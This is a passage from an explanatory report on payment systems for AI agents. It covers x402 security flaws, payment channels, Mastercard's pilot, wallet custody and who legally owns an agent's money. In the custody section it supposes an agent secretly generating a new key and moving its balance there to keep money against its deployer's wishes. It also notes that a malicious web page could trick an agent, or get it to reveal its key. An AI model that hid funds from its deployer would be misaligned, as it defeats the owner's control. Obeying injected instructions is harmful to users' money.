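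### Fixed prices and spending caps

A's payment to B used the "exact" scheme, in which the buyer signs for a fixed amount. That works poorly when the seller can't know its costs in advance. For example, a language model's answer may be 50 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or 5,000. The "upto" scheme lets the buyer sign for a maximum, and the seller sets the charge after doing the work. In an example from Base, the buyer authorises $0.10 and the seller charges $0.04.

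The buyer must trust the seller to measure usage accurately. Fireblocks, which sells software for holding and moving digital assets, warns that the protocol sets no limit on the charge below the signed maximum. In Base's example, a dishonest seller could take the full $0.10 for $0.04 of work.

Companies also mean different things by "upto". In Coinbase's version, each authorisation leads to one transfer. It uses Permit2, a contract that moves tokens when given a valid signature, and Polygon relies on Permit2's one-use numbers to stop authorisations from being reused. Thirdweb, which makes tools for blockchain developers, lets one signature cover many charges. Verges, in *Sign once, settle many times with x402*, gives the example of a user who authorises $1 and then spends $0.01 a hundred times. This is convenient in a long chat with a paid model, but it makes a copied authorisation much more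 valuable to a thief.

### Five properties and five classes of flaw

Ling and colleagues, at three universities in Hong Kong and mainland China, tested x402 against five properties that a safe payment system should have:

1. Payment integrity: every delivery has a confirmed transfer from the buyer to the seller.
2. Value consistency: the transfer covers the agreed price.
3. Context binding: an authorisation works only for the item the buyer chose.
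4. Authorisation uniqueness: one authorisation buys one delivery.
5. Execution conservation: costly work starts only after the payment is confirmed or the money is locked.

Coinbase's ordinary sequence already breaks the fifth property if the work is expensive, because B translates at step 6 and gets paid at step 7. The risk is small for a one-cent translation but grows when a single request can use a dollar's worth of computing.

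The researchers found five classes of flaw and assigned each to one of three layers. The protocol layer is the written specification. The SDK layer is the ready-made software developers use to build x402 services. The deployment layer is how a particular seller sets up that software.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-resource substitution | A payment for one item unlocks another at the same price | Protocol | Worked in 100 of 100 attempts |
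| Duplicate-settlement race | Simultaneous requests with one authorisation each get a delivery | SDK | Two deliveries for one payment in 6% of rounds |
| Allowance overdraft | Requests that together exceed the spending cap all go ahead | Protocol | 97.76% of the value unpaid in a burst, up to 100% for one long request |
| Denial of settlement | The seller delivers, but the payment does not go through | Deployment | Up to 100% of the value unpaid |
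| Hidden-compute pricing | A price based on visible output misses hidden work | Deployment | A mathematical proof, with estimates for ten models |

The substitution flaw arises because A's signature covers the payee, B, and the amount, but not the translation. If B also sells image captions for one cent, A can attach the same authorisation to a request for a caption. B still gets its cent, so the flaw mainly threatens rules attached to the item, such as stock limits or access checks. None of Coinbase's four official software kits had a reliable check against this. The Java kit compared the request with a field that identified the item, but the signature did not cover that field, so anyone could edit it.

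Ling and colleagues say the x402 specification already guarantees context binding because the signed data identify the item. Their own finding contradicts this, so x402 seems to lack a protection that was never fully specified. But Coinbase's documentation describes each payment as buying one particular resource, and a seller who relied on that description would be exposed.

The duplicate-settlement test used the real Coinbase facilitator and a seller that the researchers ran. They sent 20 simultaneous requests in each of 50 rounds, and in three rounds the seller delivered twice for one payment. The token contract accepted the nonce only once, but the second delivery had already gone out. Two x402 users later reported similar problems on the project's public issue tracker.

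The most dramatic results come from tests of Thirdweb's software for selling AI answers. The software sent text to the buyer as the model produced it and collected payment at the end. In the overdraft test, the researchers set a spending cap of one cent and sent 50 requests at once. Each passed the check because none of the others had settled yet. The service delivered text worth 47,277 units and collected 1,057, so the unpaid share was

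1 − 1,057 / 47,277 = 97.76%.

In another test, the facilitator checked payments faster than it could settle them. When its rate limit blocked every settlement, the buyer got all 50 answers without paying. The answers were worth only 11,101 units in total, or about 1.1 cents. These tests show that a seller can lose nearly everything it is owed, but they are weak evidence of how much sellers lose in practice.

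Ling and colleagues attribute the overdraft flaw to the protocol, which would mean no compliant version of "upto" could avoid it. That seems too broad, because one form of the attack uses a single $1 authorisation for up to 99 extra one-cent calls, and the Permit2 design that Coinbase and Polygon describe should prevent that form. But one-use numbers don't stop a buyer from signing several authorisations against the same balance. That attack would also work under "exact" if the seller delivered before settlement, so the order of delivery and settlement matters more than the scheme.

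### How many sellers are exposed

On 7 June 2026 the researchers went through all 24,875 entries in Coinbase's public directory of x402 services. Of the 915 merchants they found, 99.6% offered only the "exact" scheme, so nearly all relied on signatures that don't name the item. On 38% of the websites, at least two items had the same price, which is necessary for substituting one item for another.

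By contrast, only eight merchants offered "upto", with 39 services among them. So the flaw with the smallest direct loss is the most widespread, while the overdraft affects a small part of the market. These numbers measure exposure to the flaws, not actual theft. A survey of transactions could miss a duplicate delivery because the blockchain records only one valid payment. The researchers reported the first four flaws to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026.

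### Why visible output is a poor guide to price

Many AI models produce "thinking" tokens before they answer. A seller who rents such a model pays for those tokens, but the buyer never sees them. Two answers of the same length can therefore cost the seller very different amounts.

Let P be the price of a particular visible answer. Let C_min be the least it could cost the seller to produce that answer and C_max the most. A buyer whose question was cheap to answer pays P/C_min times the cost. A buyer who provokes as much hidden work as possible makes the seller spend C_max/P times what it earns. When the two ratios are multiplied, the price cancels out:

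(P / C_min) × (C_max / P) = C_max / C_min.

The seller can lower one ratio only by raising the other. If hidden and visible tokens cost the same, the right-hand side is at least 1 + Θ, where Θ is the largest possible number of hidden tokens per visible token. At least one ratio must then be √(1 + Θ) or more.

For example, an answer of 1,000 visible tokens might cost $0.01 to produce with no hidden tokens and $0.16 with 15,000, so Θ is 15. At a price of $0.01, the seller spends 16 times its revenue on the costliest question, and at $0.16, the buyer with the cheapest question pays 16 times the cost. The best compromise is $0.04, which reduces both ratios to 4. No price based only on the visible answer can bring both ratios below 4, even if the seller counts every visible token correctly.

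The proof is sound, but its accompanying estimates need careful interpretation. Ling and colleagues report manipulation ratios from 35 to 3,213 for ten models. The highest, for OpenAI's o3, is the product of 1 + Θ = 15.3 and 210, the estimated growth in *visible* output when a prompt is designed to maximize cost. A seller who charges by visible token gets paid for that growth, so 3,213 applies only to a seller who charges a flat price per call. By the theorem's measure, the gap at the best compromise is √15.3, or about 3.9, for o3 and about 1.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model with the lowest Θ. Ling and colleagues took Θ for all ten models from published work rather than measuring it themselves.

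However, flat prices are common. The directory survey found up to 2,835 services that might charge a fixed price for a variable amount of computing, and only 12 of the AI services among them used "upto". The problem can also arise without an attacker. In collections of real prompts, 15 to 25% produced more than a fivefold increase in thinking tokens. An honest buyer who asks hard questions with short answers can pay less than the computing costs, leaving other buyers or the seller to cover the difference.

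A seller can avoid the theorem's constraint by charging for the hidden tokens too. It knows how many there were because its model supplier billed it for them, and "upto" lets it pass on that charge. But the buyer can't see those tokens and has to take the seller's word for the number. Ling and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could measure the hidden work and include it in a signed price. Until sellers have something like that, one party has to bear a risk it can't check.

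### Proposed repairs

Most of the repairs are conventional. The facilitator can stop duplicate deliveries by locking each nonce when the first request arrives, much like the checkpoint that Lan and colleagues proposed for AP2. The x402 project has added a partial version for Solana that keeps a record of payments for 120 seconds. The seller can prevent unpaid deliveries by withholding the answer until settlement succeeds, though an attacker can still waste the seller's computing power. For expensive jobs, a contract can hold the buyer's maximum payment before work starts and refund the unspent part afterwards. A facilitator near its rate limit should refuse new requests before the seller does any work on them.

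To fix the substitution flaw, Ling and colleagues propose adding a hash of the whole request to the signed message. This would be difficult with USDC, because its contract uses the six fields of ERC-3009 and would reject a signature over seven. An easier way might be to compute the nonce from the request and a random value. The seller could then check that the payment belonged to the request, and the token contract would need no change. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend using part of the nonce as an identifier when several functions of one contract accept payments.

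Sellers who send answers piece by piece can combine three further measures: a limit on tokens per session, a surcharge for expected hidden tokens, and a settlement after every 1,000 tokens. In the researchers' prototype, these measures limited the loss from an interrupted answer to $0.001 and added 28 milliseconds to a typical request. They also raised network fees by about $0.002 per settlement, which is little for a long report but a fifth of the price of a one-cent call.

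No attack succeeded in what Ling and colleagues describe as 500 adversarial trials, from which they infer a success rate of at most 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But 100 of those requests were normal queries and another 100 were merely heavy on reasoning. If only the remaining 300 count as attacks, the same rule gives

3 / 300 = 1%.

That is still a good result, though the researchers designed both the attacks and the defences.

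### The x402 Foundation

Some of these repairs require changes to the shared specification, which the x402 Foundation now maintains. Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe did the early work on the foundation, and API Evangelist dates its technical charter to 31 March 2026. Coinbase finished handing over the protocol when the foundation began operating in July. The code has an open licence, so a company that dislikes the foundation's decisions can copy and modify it, though its version may be incompatible with everyone else's.

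The membership list from the Linux Foundation has 17 premier, 18 general and five associate members. The three card networks that joined are all premier members, as are Google, Amazon Web Services and Stripe. Thirdweb and Microsoft were among the early supporters named in April, but neither was a member in July. OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list, so companies that move money have a much larger presence than companies that build the leading AI models.

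The foundation maintains documents and code but doesn't hold or move money. Circle similarly says that the protocol defines how buyer and seller negotiate, while the payment method and the facilitator move the funds. Version 2 built on that separation to allow for cards and bank transfers. But by Ling and colleagues' count in May 2026, USDC still accounted for 98.8% of x402's dollar volume on Ethereum-compatible networks.

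## Paying thousands of times and settling once

Under x402's basic scheme, every call leads to its own blockchain transaction. This works for an agent that buys a few translations, but not for one that pays for a language model's answer as the words arrive. *Sessions*, a guide to Stripe and Tempo's Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), uses a price of $0.000025 per token. Coinbase's fee of $0.001 per transaction would be 40 times that price. Paying for each token separately would also be too slow. Tempo, a blockchain built for stablecoin payments, takes about half a second to make a transaction final, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take more than eight minutes if each token had to wait for its own payment.

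A monthly bill would solve both problems, but a seller has little reason to give credit to an agent it has never dealt with. A payment channel removes the need for credit because the buyer locks up money first.

### A deposit and a running total

Suppose agent A wants agent B to translate 300 paragraphs at $0.01 each.

1. A locks a deposit, say $10, in an escrow on the blockchain and names B as the only payee.
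2. A sends the first paragraph with a voucher, a signed promise that lets B collect $0.01.
3. With the second paragraph A signs a voucher for $0.02, and with the third a voucher for $0.03. Each voucher states the running total, not the price of one job.
4. B checks each signature, and checks that the total has risen by the right amount and is still within the deposit.
5. At the end B submits only the last voucher. The escrow pays B $3 and returns $7 to A.

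In general, let D be the deposit and v_k the total on voucher k. B earns v_k − v_(k−1) for job k and accepts voucher k only if v_(k−1) < v_k ≤ D. After n jobs, B receives v_n and A gets back D − v_n. B gains nothing by also submitting old vouchers, because the escrow records what it has already paid and pays only the difference.

The deposit also prevents one of the attacks on x402, in which a buyer signs several authorisations against the same balance, because money in the channel can go only to B or back to A. But if two copies of one voucher reach two of B's servers at once, each server could still translate a paragraph for it. MPP's guide therefore requires a shared record that only one server can update at a time.

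These channels carry payments in only one direction. If B wants to buy something from A, it needs a second channel. B also can't spend a voucher, so to pay agent C it must either redeem its vouchers first or keep other money in reserve.

### The cost per payment

If F_open and F_close are the fees for opening and closing the channel and s is the cost of one signature, the average cost of n payments is

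c(n) = (F_open + F_close)/n + s.

MPP's documentation puts Tempo's fees below one cent. Taking a full cent for each transaction gives a cautious estimate of $0.02 for the pair.

| Payments (n) | Fees per payment | Compared with a $0.01 price | Compared with a $0.000025 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.002 | 20% | 80 times the price |
| 10,000 | $0.000002 | 0.02% | 8% |

The last term hardly matters, because checking a signature takes microseconds. Even if a processor cost $1 an hour, 100 microseconds of its time would cost about three millionths of a cent. The overhead is small only if the agent comes back often enough. With these fees, 20 payments of one cent bring the overhead down to 10% of the price, but it takes 8,000 payments of $0.000025 to do the same.

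Tempo's *MPP Sessions* compares a channel to a petrol pump that places a hold on a card and charges the final amount afterwards. Tempo promises two blockchain transactions "whether 10 or 10,000 vouchers" are exchanged, and capacity for at least a million payments a second. The capacity claim is plausible in that vouchers never touch the blockchain, so the limit depends on the sellers' own servers. The promise of two transactions holds only if the seller waits until the end to collect all its money.

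Many sellers will not want to wait until a session ends to collect. In the guide's sample settings, the seller collects whenever a minute has passed, $10 has accumulated or the buyer has used 10,000 units, whichever comes first. MPP's *An improved sessions experience* lists how much gas, the unit in which blockchains measure computing work, each step uses. Opening a channel takes 294,425 units of gas, a settlement 301,631 and closing 62,913. An hour-long session with one payment a second therefore uses about 183 units of gas per payment if the seller settles once, and about 5,126, or 28 times as much, if the seller settles every minute.

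### What each side can lose

If A disappears after sending its last voucher, B can still redeem the $3. At worst, B has translated one paragraph that A never pays for.

If B disappears, A may have paid for one paragraph that never arrives. The rest of the deposit is safe, but to withdraw it, A must ask the escrow to close the channel and then, according to Tempo's code documentation, wait 15 minutes. An agent that fails to close its channels can leave money idle in many of them.

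The waiting period is meant to protect B. *Close & Withdraw*, from the documentation for Viem, a programming library for blockchain developers, recommends that the payee close the channel where possible, since it can present the final voucher immediately. But if B stays offline for the full 15 minutes, A can withdraw everything B has not yet settled, including the price of finished work. In the example, B would lose all $3. A dishonest buyer could wait for an outage. A company with staff on call can keep that risk small, but the deadline would be too short for an agent that runs only now and then.

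B can also lose the money through its own carelessness. B needs a signed message to claim the money, and if it keeps its only copy in working memory, a restart erases the message.

A voucher doesn't show that the work was any good. Paying in small steps limits the loss, because A can stop after one bad paragraph, but some buyers sign vouchers for more than they have used. MPP's seller documentation states that the excess is not earned revenue and has the seller's server collect only the spending it has recorded. A dishonest seller could keep a false record and collect the whole signed amount.

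Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, make the same complaint about all three x402 schemes. Who gets the money depends on the buyer's signature and the seller's own accounts, and none of the schemes has a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. They work for XDC AI and have their own protocol to promote, a set of rules for using an existing kind of escrow to hold the money for flights and other refundable purchases until the seller delivers. Still, they are sensible to treat such purchases differently from small ones, because a buyer can afford to lose the price of one paragraph but not of a hotel booking.

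### The Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe and the investment firm Paradigm developed Tempo, whose main network opened on 18 March 2026, the day MPP came out. At launch, Tempo listed more than 100 services that accepted MPP. An MPP exchange begins much like an x402 one, and according to Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments*, a program that uses MPP can also buy from existing x402 sellers.

MPP differs mainly in separating the kind of payment from the rail. An agent can pay once for one thing (a "charge") or pay as it goes (a "session"), and on Tempo a session works as a payment channel. Tempo suggests that a coordinating agent could open separate sessions with a search agent, a summarising agent and a fact-checking agent, and settle with each at the end. Agents would then be paying agents, although the example doesn't specify who owns the three that get paid.

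Tempo has since built the channel into the blockchain's own software and advertises savings of up to 72%, but that figure covers only opening a channel in the most favourable case. The saving is about 55% for opening a channel, settling once and closing it. It falls to about 17% if neither the escrow nor the seller has held a balance before, because a first settlement with a new payee now costs 79% more than before. Agents that keep finding new sellers therefore save the least.

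Other companies have extended MPP to more rails. Stripe added cards and digital wallets, Visa wrote a card specification, and the payments company Lightspark added Bitcoin's Lightning network. Visa (2026) mentions micropayments for calls to software services among the uses. But Stripe's minimum MPP payment is $0.50 by card, compared with $0.01 in USDC, and MPP's *Session* lists versions for Tempo, Solana, Stellar and Lightning but none for cards. A card network could run a session by placing a hold and charging later, as in Tempo's petrol pump example. For now, the card extension looks more useful for single purchases.

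MPP isn't yet an internet standard. Its core, *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Meagher, Weinstein and Kaliski, 2026), is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force. The scheme works with any payment method that someone has registered and described.

### Batch settlement in x402

Two months after MPP's launch, x402 got payment channels too. In *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement*, Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent works in a loop of planning, acting, paying and observing, so its fees grow with every step if each payment is settled separately. Under their scheme, the agent pays most of those fees per session instead of per step.

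x402's *Batch Settlement* adds a second kind of batching. Besides combining the payments within a channel, the seller can claim the latest vouchers from many channels in one transaction, up to 100 in the sample settings. A separate transaction then moves the claimed money to the seller's address. The sample seller claims every minute and collects every five minutes, while a buyer who wants to withdraw on its own must wait a day. Compared with Tempo's 15 minutes, this gives a seller much more time to recover from an outage and keeps the buyer's money locked for longer if the seller has gone.

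By default, the buyer's software deposits only five times the maximum price of a request, or $0.05 for a service that charges up to $0.01. At full price the channel needs another deposit after five calls, so 10,000 calls would take 2,000 deposits, each of them a blockchain transaction. To get close to the cost in the table above, the buyer has to lock up about $100 at the start. A developer setting the size of the deposit therefore has to choose between cheap payments and a small sum at risk.

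Claims and refunds need a signature on the seller's side, and the seller can either keep the signing key or let its facilitator sign. Keeping the key is more work, but it lets any facilitator submit the claims. A seller that leaves the key with its facilitator has to empty its old channels before switching to another facilitator.

Few sellers seem to have adopted the scheme quickly. When Ling and colleagues surveyed Coinbase's directory four weeks after the announcement, nearly all merchants still offered only single payments at a fixed price.

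### L402 and the Lightning network

Bitcoin developers had a network of payment channels years before MPP or x402 existed. The Lightning network links two-way channels into routes, so A can pay B through intermediaries without opening a channel to B. B creates a secret and gives A its hash. A and each intermediary promise to pay the next party on the route if that party presents the secret. When B reveals the secret to collect, each intermediary can use it to collect from the party before it.

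L402, a protocol from Lightning Labs, uses that secret as a receipt. B's server answers a request with status code 402, a Lightning invoice and an access token. A pays the invoice, learns the secret and repeats the request with the token and the secret attached. B hashes the secret and compares the result with the token, so it doesn't have to look up the payment.

With L402, B can let one token cover many requests, so A can buy in bulk as well as one request at a time. When A buys in bulk, it pays before it uses the service, and if B disappears, A loses the unused part. A buyer with an escrow would get that money back. MPP's Lightning sessions are also described as prepaid, so their buyers probably carry a similar risk. The Lightning network's own currency is bitcoin rather than a stablecoin, which is a drawback for a program that has to keep to a budget in dollars.

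### Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines

Mastercard also uses vouchers, but backs them with its own guarantee instead of the locked deposit used by the other systems. Its product page gives the example of a coffee shop that wants webpages.

1. The shop's agent finds suppliers for photographs, text, a domain name and hosting, and presents a plan with an estimated budget.
2. The shop approves the plan and sets a spending limit. It can fund the purchases from a card, a stablecoin wallet or a line of credit. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, records the authorisation.
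3. The agent buys the services and pays with vouchers, which the suppliers can check without waiting for a blockchain.
4. Each supplier collects its vouchers, submits them together and is free to choose ordinary currency or a stablecoin for the payout.

Mastercard keeps the permissions on public blockchains so that several parties can check whether an agent is following instructions (Weiss, 2026, *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*). The first blockchains include Polygon, Solana and Base.

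A limit that covers several suppliers saves the shop from making a deposit with each one. But the agent can then sign vouchers that together exceed the limit, a problem that a channel doesn't have. If the limit is $100 and the agent signs vouchers for $60 to the photographer and $60 to the hosting company, each voucher looks fine by itself. Someone has to track the total across all suppliers. A wallet service that signs every voucher could do this, and Mastercard's guarantee would matter most when that check failed. The product page promises "Mastercard-backed settlement" but doesn't give the guarantee's price or conditions, which will determine how much it is worth to a supplier.

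In October 2026 Mastercard demonstrated the service at the Cloudflare Connect conference. According to the crypto news outlet The Block, the marketing agency Hype asked an agent to prepare a sample campaign for a new protein bar and approved a budget. The agent bought social media research from the company AIsa and eight images through Cloudflare's AI Gateway. It made nine payments, using x402 messages and signed vouchers. Coinbase supplied the wallet infrastructure that funded the agent, and Base was the settlement network. BVNK, a stablecoin company that Mastercard bought in August, served as the agent's wallet.

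The demonstration showed that the parts work together and that an agent can buy from two companies without a customer account at either. *Mastercard* (2026), from the German trade outlet etailment, describes the two sellers as independent of each other, but both were Mastercard's partners in the pilot, so the agent never dealt with a seller from outside the project. Nine payments are also too few to test batching. One was probably for the research and eight for the images, which would have left AIsa with a single voucher and nothing to combine it with.

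In its June announcement, Mastercard had imagined agents that "transact with each other continuously at high velocity". In October, both payees were services run by companies that collect the money. This is the second of the three cases, in which an agent buys from a business's software. Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's product chief, sounded more cautious in his interview with Weiss than in the announcement. He didn't expect the service to bring in much revenue in the following year, and he was less sure about payments between machines than about chatbots that help people shop. Developers can now try the service, but it is still a pilot that Mastercard doesn't yet sell.

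### What batching hides from the ledger

When each call has its own transaction on a public blockchain, anyone can count the payments and see the size of each. With a channel, only the buyer and the seller can see most of that detail. Tempo's *Module ITIP20ChannelReserve* shows what the blockchain stores for each channel: the payer, the payee, the token, the deposit, the total settled so far and some technical fields. A settlement also reveals how much the seller has just collected, but not the number of payments, the price of each or what the buyer bought. A's $3 to B would look the same if B had sold one long report instead of 300 paragraphs.

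Anyone who estimates agents' activity from transactions will therefore count too few payments and overstate their average size. In the x402 version, the seller's money also arrives in a separate transfer from the escrow, so an analyst who looks only at token transfers could miss which buyers it came from. The claims record that information.

Receipts are harder to check too. An MPP session receipt identifies the channel, and the buyer gets a transaction number only when the channel closes. Even then, the buyer can confirm only the total from the ledger. A person who wants to know what her agent spent $3 on has to keep its vouchers and receipts, or trust the agent's account.

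Lightning hides more, because the Bitcoin ledger shows channels opening and closing but not the payments that pass through them. A and B may also never share a channel that would connect them on the ledger.

Mastercard's design puts the permission on a public ledger and the purchases elsewhere. Outsiders may see that a coffee shop gave an agent a spending limit. But if the suppliers choose to be paid in dollars in a bank account, there may be no public transfer showing how the agent used that limit. Mastercard will see the redemptions, but how much it learns about each purchase depends on how much detail suppliers have to submit with their vouchers.

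## Who holds an agent's money and who owns it

When agent B closes its payment channel and collects $3, the blockchain records the money at B's address, but not who can spend it next. That depends on who can use the key to the address, and on whether a company or a contract checks each payment first. Legal ownership is separate, because one person can own money that someone else controls.

The table starts with the arrangement that gives the agent the least control.

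| Arrangement | Example | Who can spend | Who can change the rules | Who can take the money back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a person's account | Coinbase for Agents | The person, and the agent as far as she allows | The person | The person, whose account it is |
| Wallet run by a provider | Coinbase's Agentic Wallet, AgentCore payments | The agent, if the provider agrees to sign | Whoever manages the account or the agent's budget | Whoever can log in to the wallet |
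| Contract with a restricted key | Coinbase's Spend Permissions | The owner, and the agent up to an allowance | The owner | The owner |
| Key the agent can read | Any ordinary blockchain key | Anyone with a copy | Nobody, as the key has no limits | Anyone with a copy who acts in time |
| Key that only protected hardware can read | An agent sealed in an enclave | The program inside | Nobody, unless the program allows it | Nobody, unless the program allows it |

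### Borrowing a person's account

Coinbase for Agents, launched on 11 June, connects an agent to its user's Coinbase account so that it can trade (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The user can give the agent an isolated portfolio, from which it can't see her other holdings, or let it use the main account. At launch, Coinbase promised x402 payments and exact rules on trade size and spending "soon". Without those rules, the most dependable limit on losses is the amount in the isolated portfolio, and an agent using the main account might lose much more.

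Lincoln Murr, Coinbase's head of AI product, said the safety features partly addressed the fear of "what happens if your AI goes rogue", according to The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots*. The setup creates a smaller risk because the command-line version needs an access key for Coinbase's developer platform, which an agent with unrestricted access to the user's computer may be able to read.

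About two weeks earlier, Coinbase had released a similar connection for Base accounts. In Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026), the company contrasts it with "siloed agentic wallets" because the user's trades and history stay in one account, whether the user or the agent acts. In both products, the agent has no money of its own, and the user can disconnect it.

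### A wallet that a company runs

Coinbase also sells a siloed wallet. Its Agentic Wallet, released in February 2026, gives an agent a separate balance in USDC. When the agent requests a payment, Coinbase checks it against per-session and per-transaction caps, screens the recipient, and signs the transaction with a key that stays on Coinbase's systems.

The agent never gets the key to this wallet, and Coinbase can block a transfer before it reaches the blockchain, so Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* overstates the agent's control when it calls this a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent". The agent does have more independence than one using a borrowed account. It can set up a paid service, collect the income and keep it for the next task, which gives it the first three of the four abilities.

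Whether the deployer can take the money back may depend on who can open an email inbox, because logging in to the wallet requires a one-time code sent by email. Base's *Wallet setup* has the user tell the agent to sign in with an email address, so a person who gives her own address can log in later and move the money. If an agent signed up with an inbox that only it could open, the person who deployed it might be unable to log in, though Coinbase could still refuse to sign the wallet's transactions.

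Amazon's cloud business, AWS, divides control among more parties. Its payment service became generally available on 18 August 2026, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). It serves developers who build agents for other people, and the wallets come from Coinbase or from Privy, a wallet company that belongs to Stripe. A payment takes four steps:

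1. The end user puts money in the wallet on the provider's own site, which the agent can't reach.
2. In a separate decision, she grants the agent permission to spend.
3. The developer opens a payment session with a maximum amount and an expiry time. A sample in AWS's developer guide allows $100 over 60 minutes.
4. When the agent meets a price, AgentCore checks what is left of the session's budget. If the price fits, AgentCore uses a short-lived token to have the wallet provider sign the payment.

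The budget check runs outside the language model, so a malicious web page that tricks the agent can't raise the cap. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* also describes separate logins for setting budgets and making payments. Each login can do only one of these, so an agent can't use the payment login to raise its own spending cap.

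However, the cap applies to each session separately, so a developer who opened a new $100 session every hour would let the agent spend up to $2,400 a day. The user therefore relies on the permission she grants and the amount she puts in the wallet to protect her from a careless developer. She can revoke the permission or withdraw the money at any time.

AWS says in one passage that the user holds the keys and in another that the wallet provider holds them "in self-custody". Probably the provider stores the key and the user's login controls when it is used to sign. If so, the user has to rely on the provider to stay in business and honour her login, which she wouldn't have to do if she kept the key herself.

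### A limit written into the account

A smart-contract account moves the check on spending from a company's servers to the blockchain. The account is a program that lets more than one key authorize payments. The owner's key gives full control of the account, while the agent's key allows only what the program permits.

Suppose the owner allows the agent $20 a day. The contract keeps a running total s of what the agent has spent that day and accepts a payment p only if

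s + p ≤ 20.

It resets s to zero when the next day starts. A thief who steals the agent's key can take $20 a day until the owner notices and cancels the key. If she is away for ten days, she loses up to $200, even if the account holds $5,000.

Coinbase's Spend Permissions work roughly like this, and AWS names them as the way a user with a Coinbase wallet delegates spending to an agent. The agent's developer can't raise the allowance without the owner's key. But some contracts let an administrator replace their code, in which case the administrator ultimately controls the rules, including the allowance.

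### A key the agent can read

The next arrangement, in which the agent holds its own key, requires no product. An agent that can run code can generate a key with free software in a fraction of a second, or a developer can paste an existing key into the agent's settings. The agent then signs its own payments and can spend the whole balance without a session cap or anyone's approval.

AWS warns developers against leaving wallet credentials in agent code, because a compromised agent can reveal them. An attacker who gets the agent to print a raw key once can empty the address from anywhere, and the blockchain will process the theft as a normal payment.

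The deployer can usually do the same, because she runs the computer that stores the key and can copy it to move the money. To keep the money, an agent could generate a second key and send the balance to that key's address first, but it would have to store the new key somewhere. The deployer could find it on her own disk, but might not find it on a server the agent had rented with its own money. This is the first arrangement on the scale under which an agent could get the fourth ability, holding money against its deployer's wishes. It would have to act secretly and keep the new key safe.

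### A key that no person can read

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't inspect. According to Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)*, its wallet keys are already created and used inside an AWS enclave, and the unencrypted key is never exposed, "not even to Coinbase".

Keeping the key in an enclave protects it from theft but doesn't give the agent control, because the enclave signs for whoever presents a valid login and passes the checks. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) calls such wallets "true self-custody" but also lists caps and automatic blocking. The phrase is accurate only in the sense that nobody at Coinbase can read the key.

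An agent has exclusive control only if the program that decides on payments also runs inside the enclave and the enclave accepts instructions only from that program. The developer has to leave out any means of updating the program, since she could use an update to send herself the money. Outsiders can check part of this through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the program it is running.

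Even then the agent depends on other people. If its language model runs on another company's servers, that company can change the model or cut off the agent's access. Whoever owns the hardware can unplug it, and then no one can move the money unless the program kept a backup of its key that another enclave can open. Neither Coinbase nor AWS sells such an arrangement as an agent wallet.

### Truth Terminal's fortune

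Truth Terminal, the best-known rich AI, had less control over its money than any agent in the table. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, made the chatbot from an open Llama model. It posted on X about a religion it had invented. Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, reports that the investor Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal $50,000, but cautions that many details of the story are hard to confirm.

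In October 2024 the bot began to promote GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency. An unidentified person had created the coin, according to Tech Policy Press' *The rise and fall and rise again*. The coin's total market value later reached almost $900 million, and the bot's holdings made it a millionaire on paper.

Unchained quotes a post from that month in which the bot wrote, "I have no personal autonomy, because I have no wallet." Brian Armstrong of Coinbase offered to help set up a wallet that the bot itself would control. On 20 October, the bot misspelled a word. Traders decided that a human must be writing the posts, and GOAT fell by nearly 60%.

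During the sell-off, Ayrey denied writing the posts but said he controlled the wallet and planned to move it to a legal entity, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. His control of the wallet should have worried traders more than the typo, since a language model can misspell a word on its own but this one couldn't sell any coins.

Ayrey's own statement is the main evidence, and later reports are consistent with it. Tech Policy Press describes him as the bot's proxy, who consulted it and then acted for it. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reports that he also sold the bot's holdings of another joke coin privately, on condition that the buyer "held responsibly". The bot could express wishes about the money, but a person decided whether to carry them out.

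Ayrey has since been building a non-profit foundation intended to protect Truth Terminal's autonomy until governments give AI legal rights, according to Telegrafi's *A guy who made millions from cryptocurrencies*. A foundation can own a wallet, which the bot currently can't do.

### Why software owns nothing

In law, only a person can own property. Persons include human beings and certain organisations, such as companies and foundations, that legislators have chosen to treat as persons. China's Civil Code, for example, applies to natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations. American, British and EU law likewise have no category of owner that an AI system fits. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU might eventually create an "electronic person" status for the most advanced robots, but the EU has not done so.

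The income from an agent's work therefore normally belongs to the person or company that uses the agent to do business. American law on electronic contracts treats automated software as a tool and holds its user to the deals it makes. If a firm runs the translating agent and a customer pays five cents for a paragraph, the firm has earned the five cents, even if nobody there knows about the sale.

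Several parties, such as the developer, the user and the company that hosts the agent, may have a claim to an agent's money, and their contracts will usually determine who owns it. Owning the machine doesn't automatically make someone the owner of the money. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court rejected Stephen Thaler's attempt to patent two inventions that he attributed to his AI system, DABUS. The court held that DABUS could not be an inventor because it was not a person, and that Thaler did not acquire the right to patent the inventions merely because he owned the machine. Payments are simpler than inventions, though, because a customer normally has a contract with an identifiable seller.

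If the translating agent's key exists only inside an enclave, the firm may legally own the money but be unable to spend it. A court can order the firm to pay a debt from other funds, but a court order can't make the enclave sign a payment. Conversely, a thief who copies a readable key controls the money without owning it.

### Companies run by software

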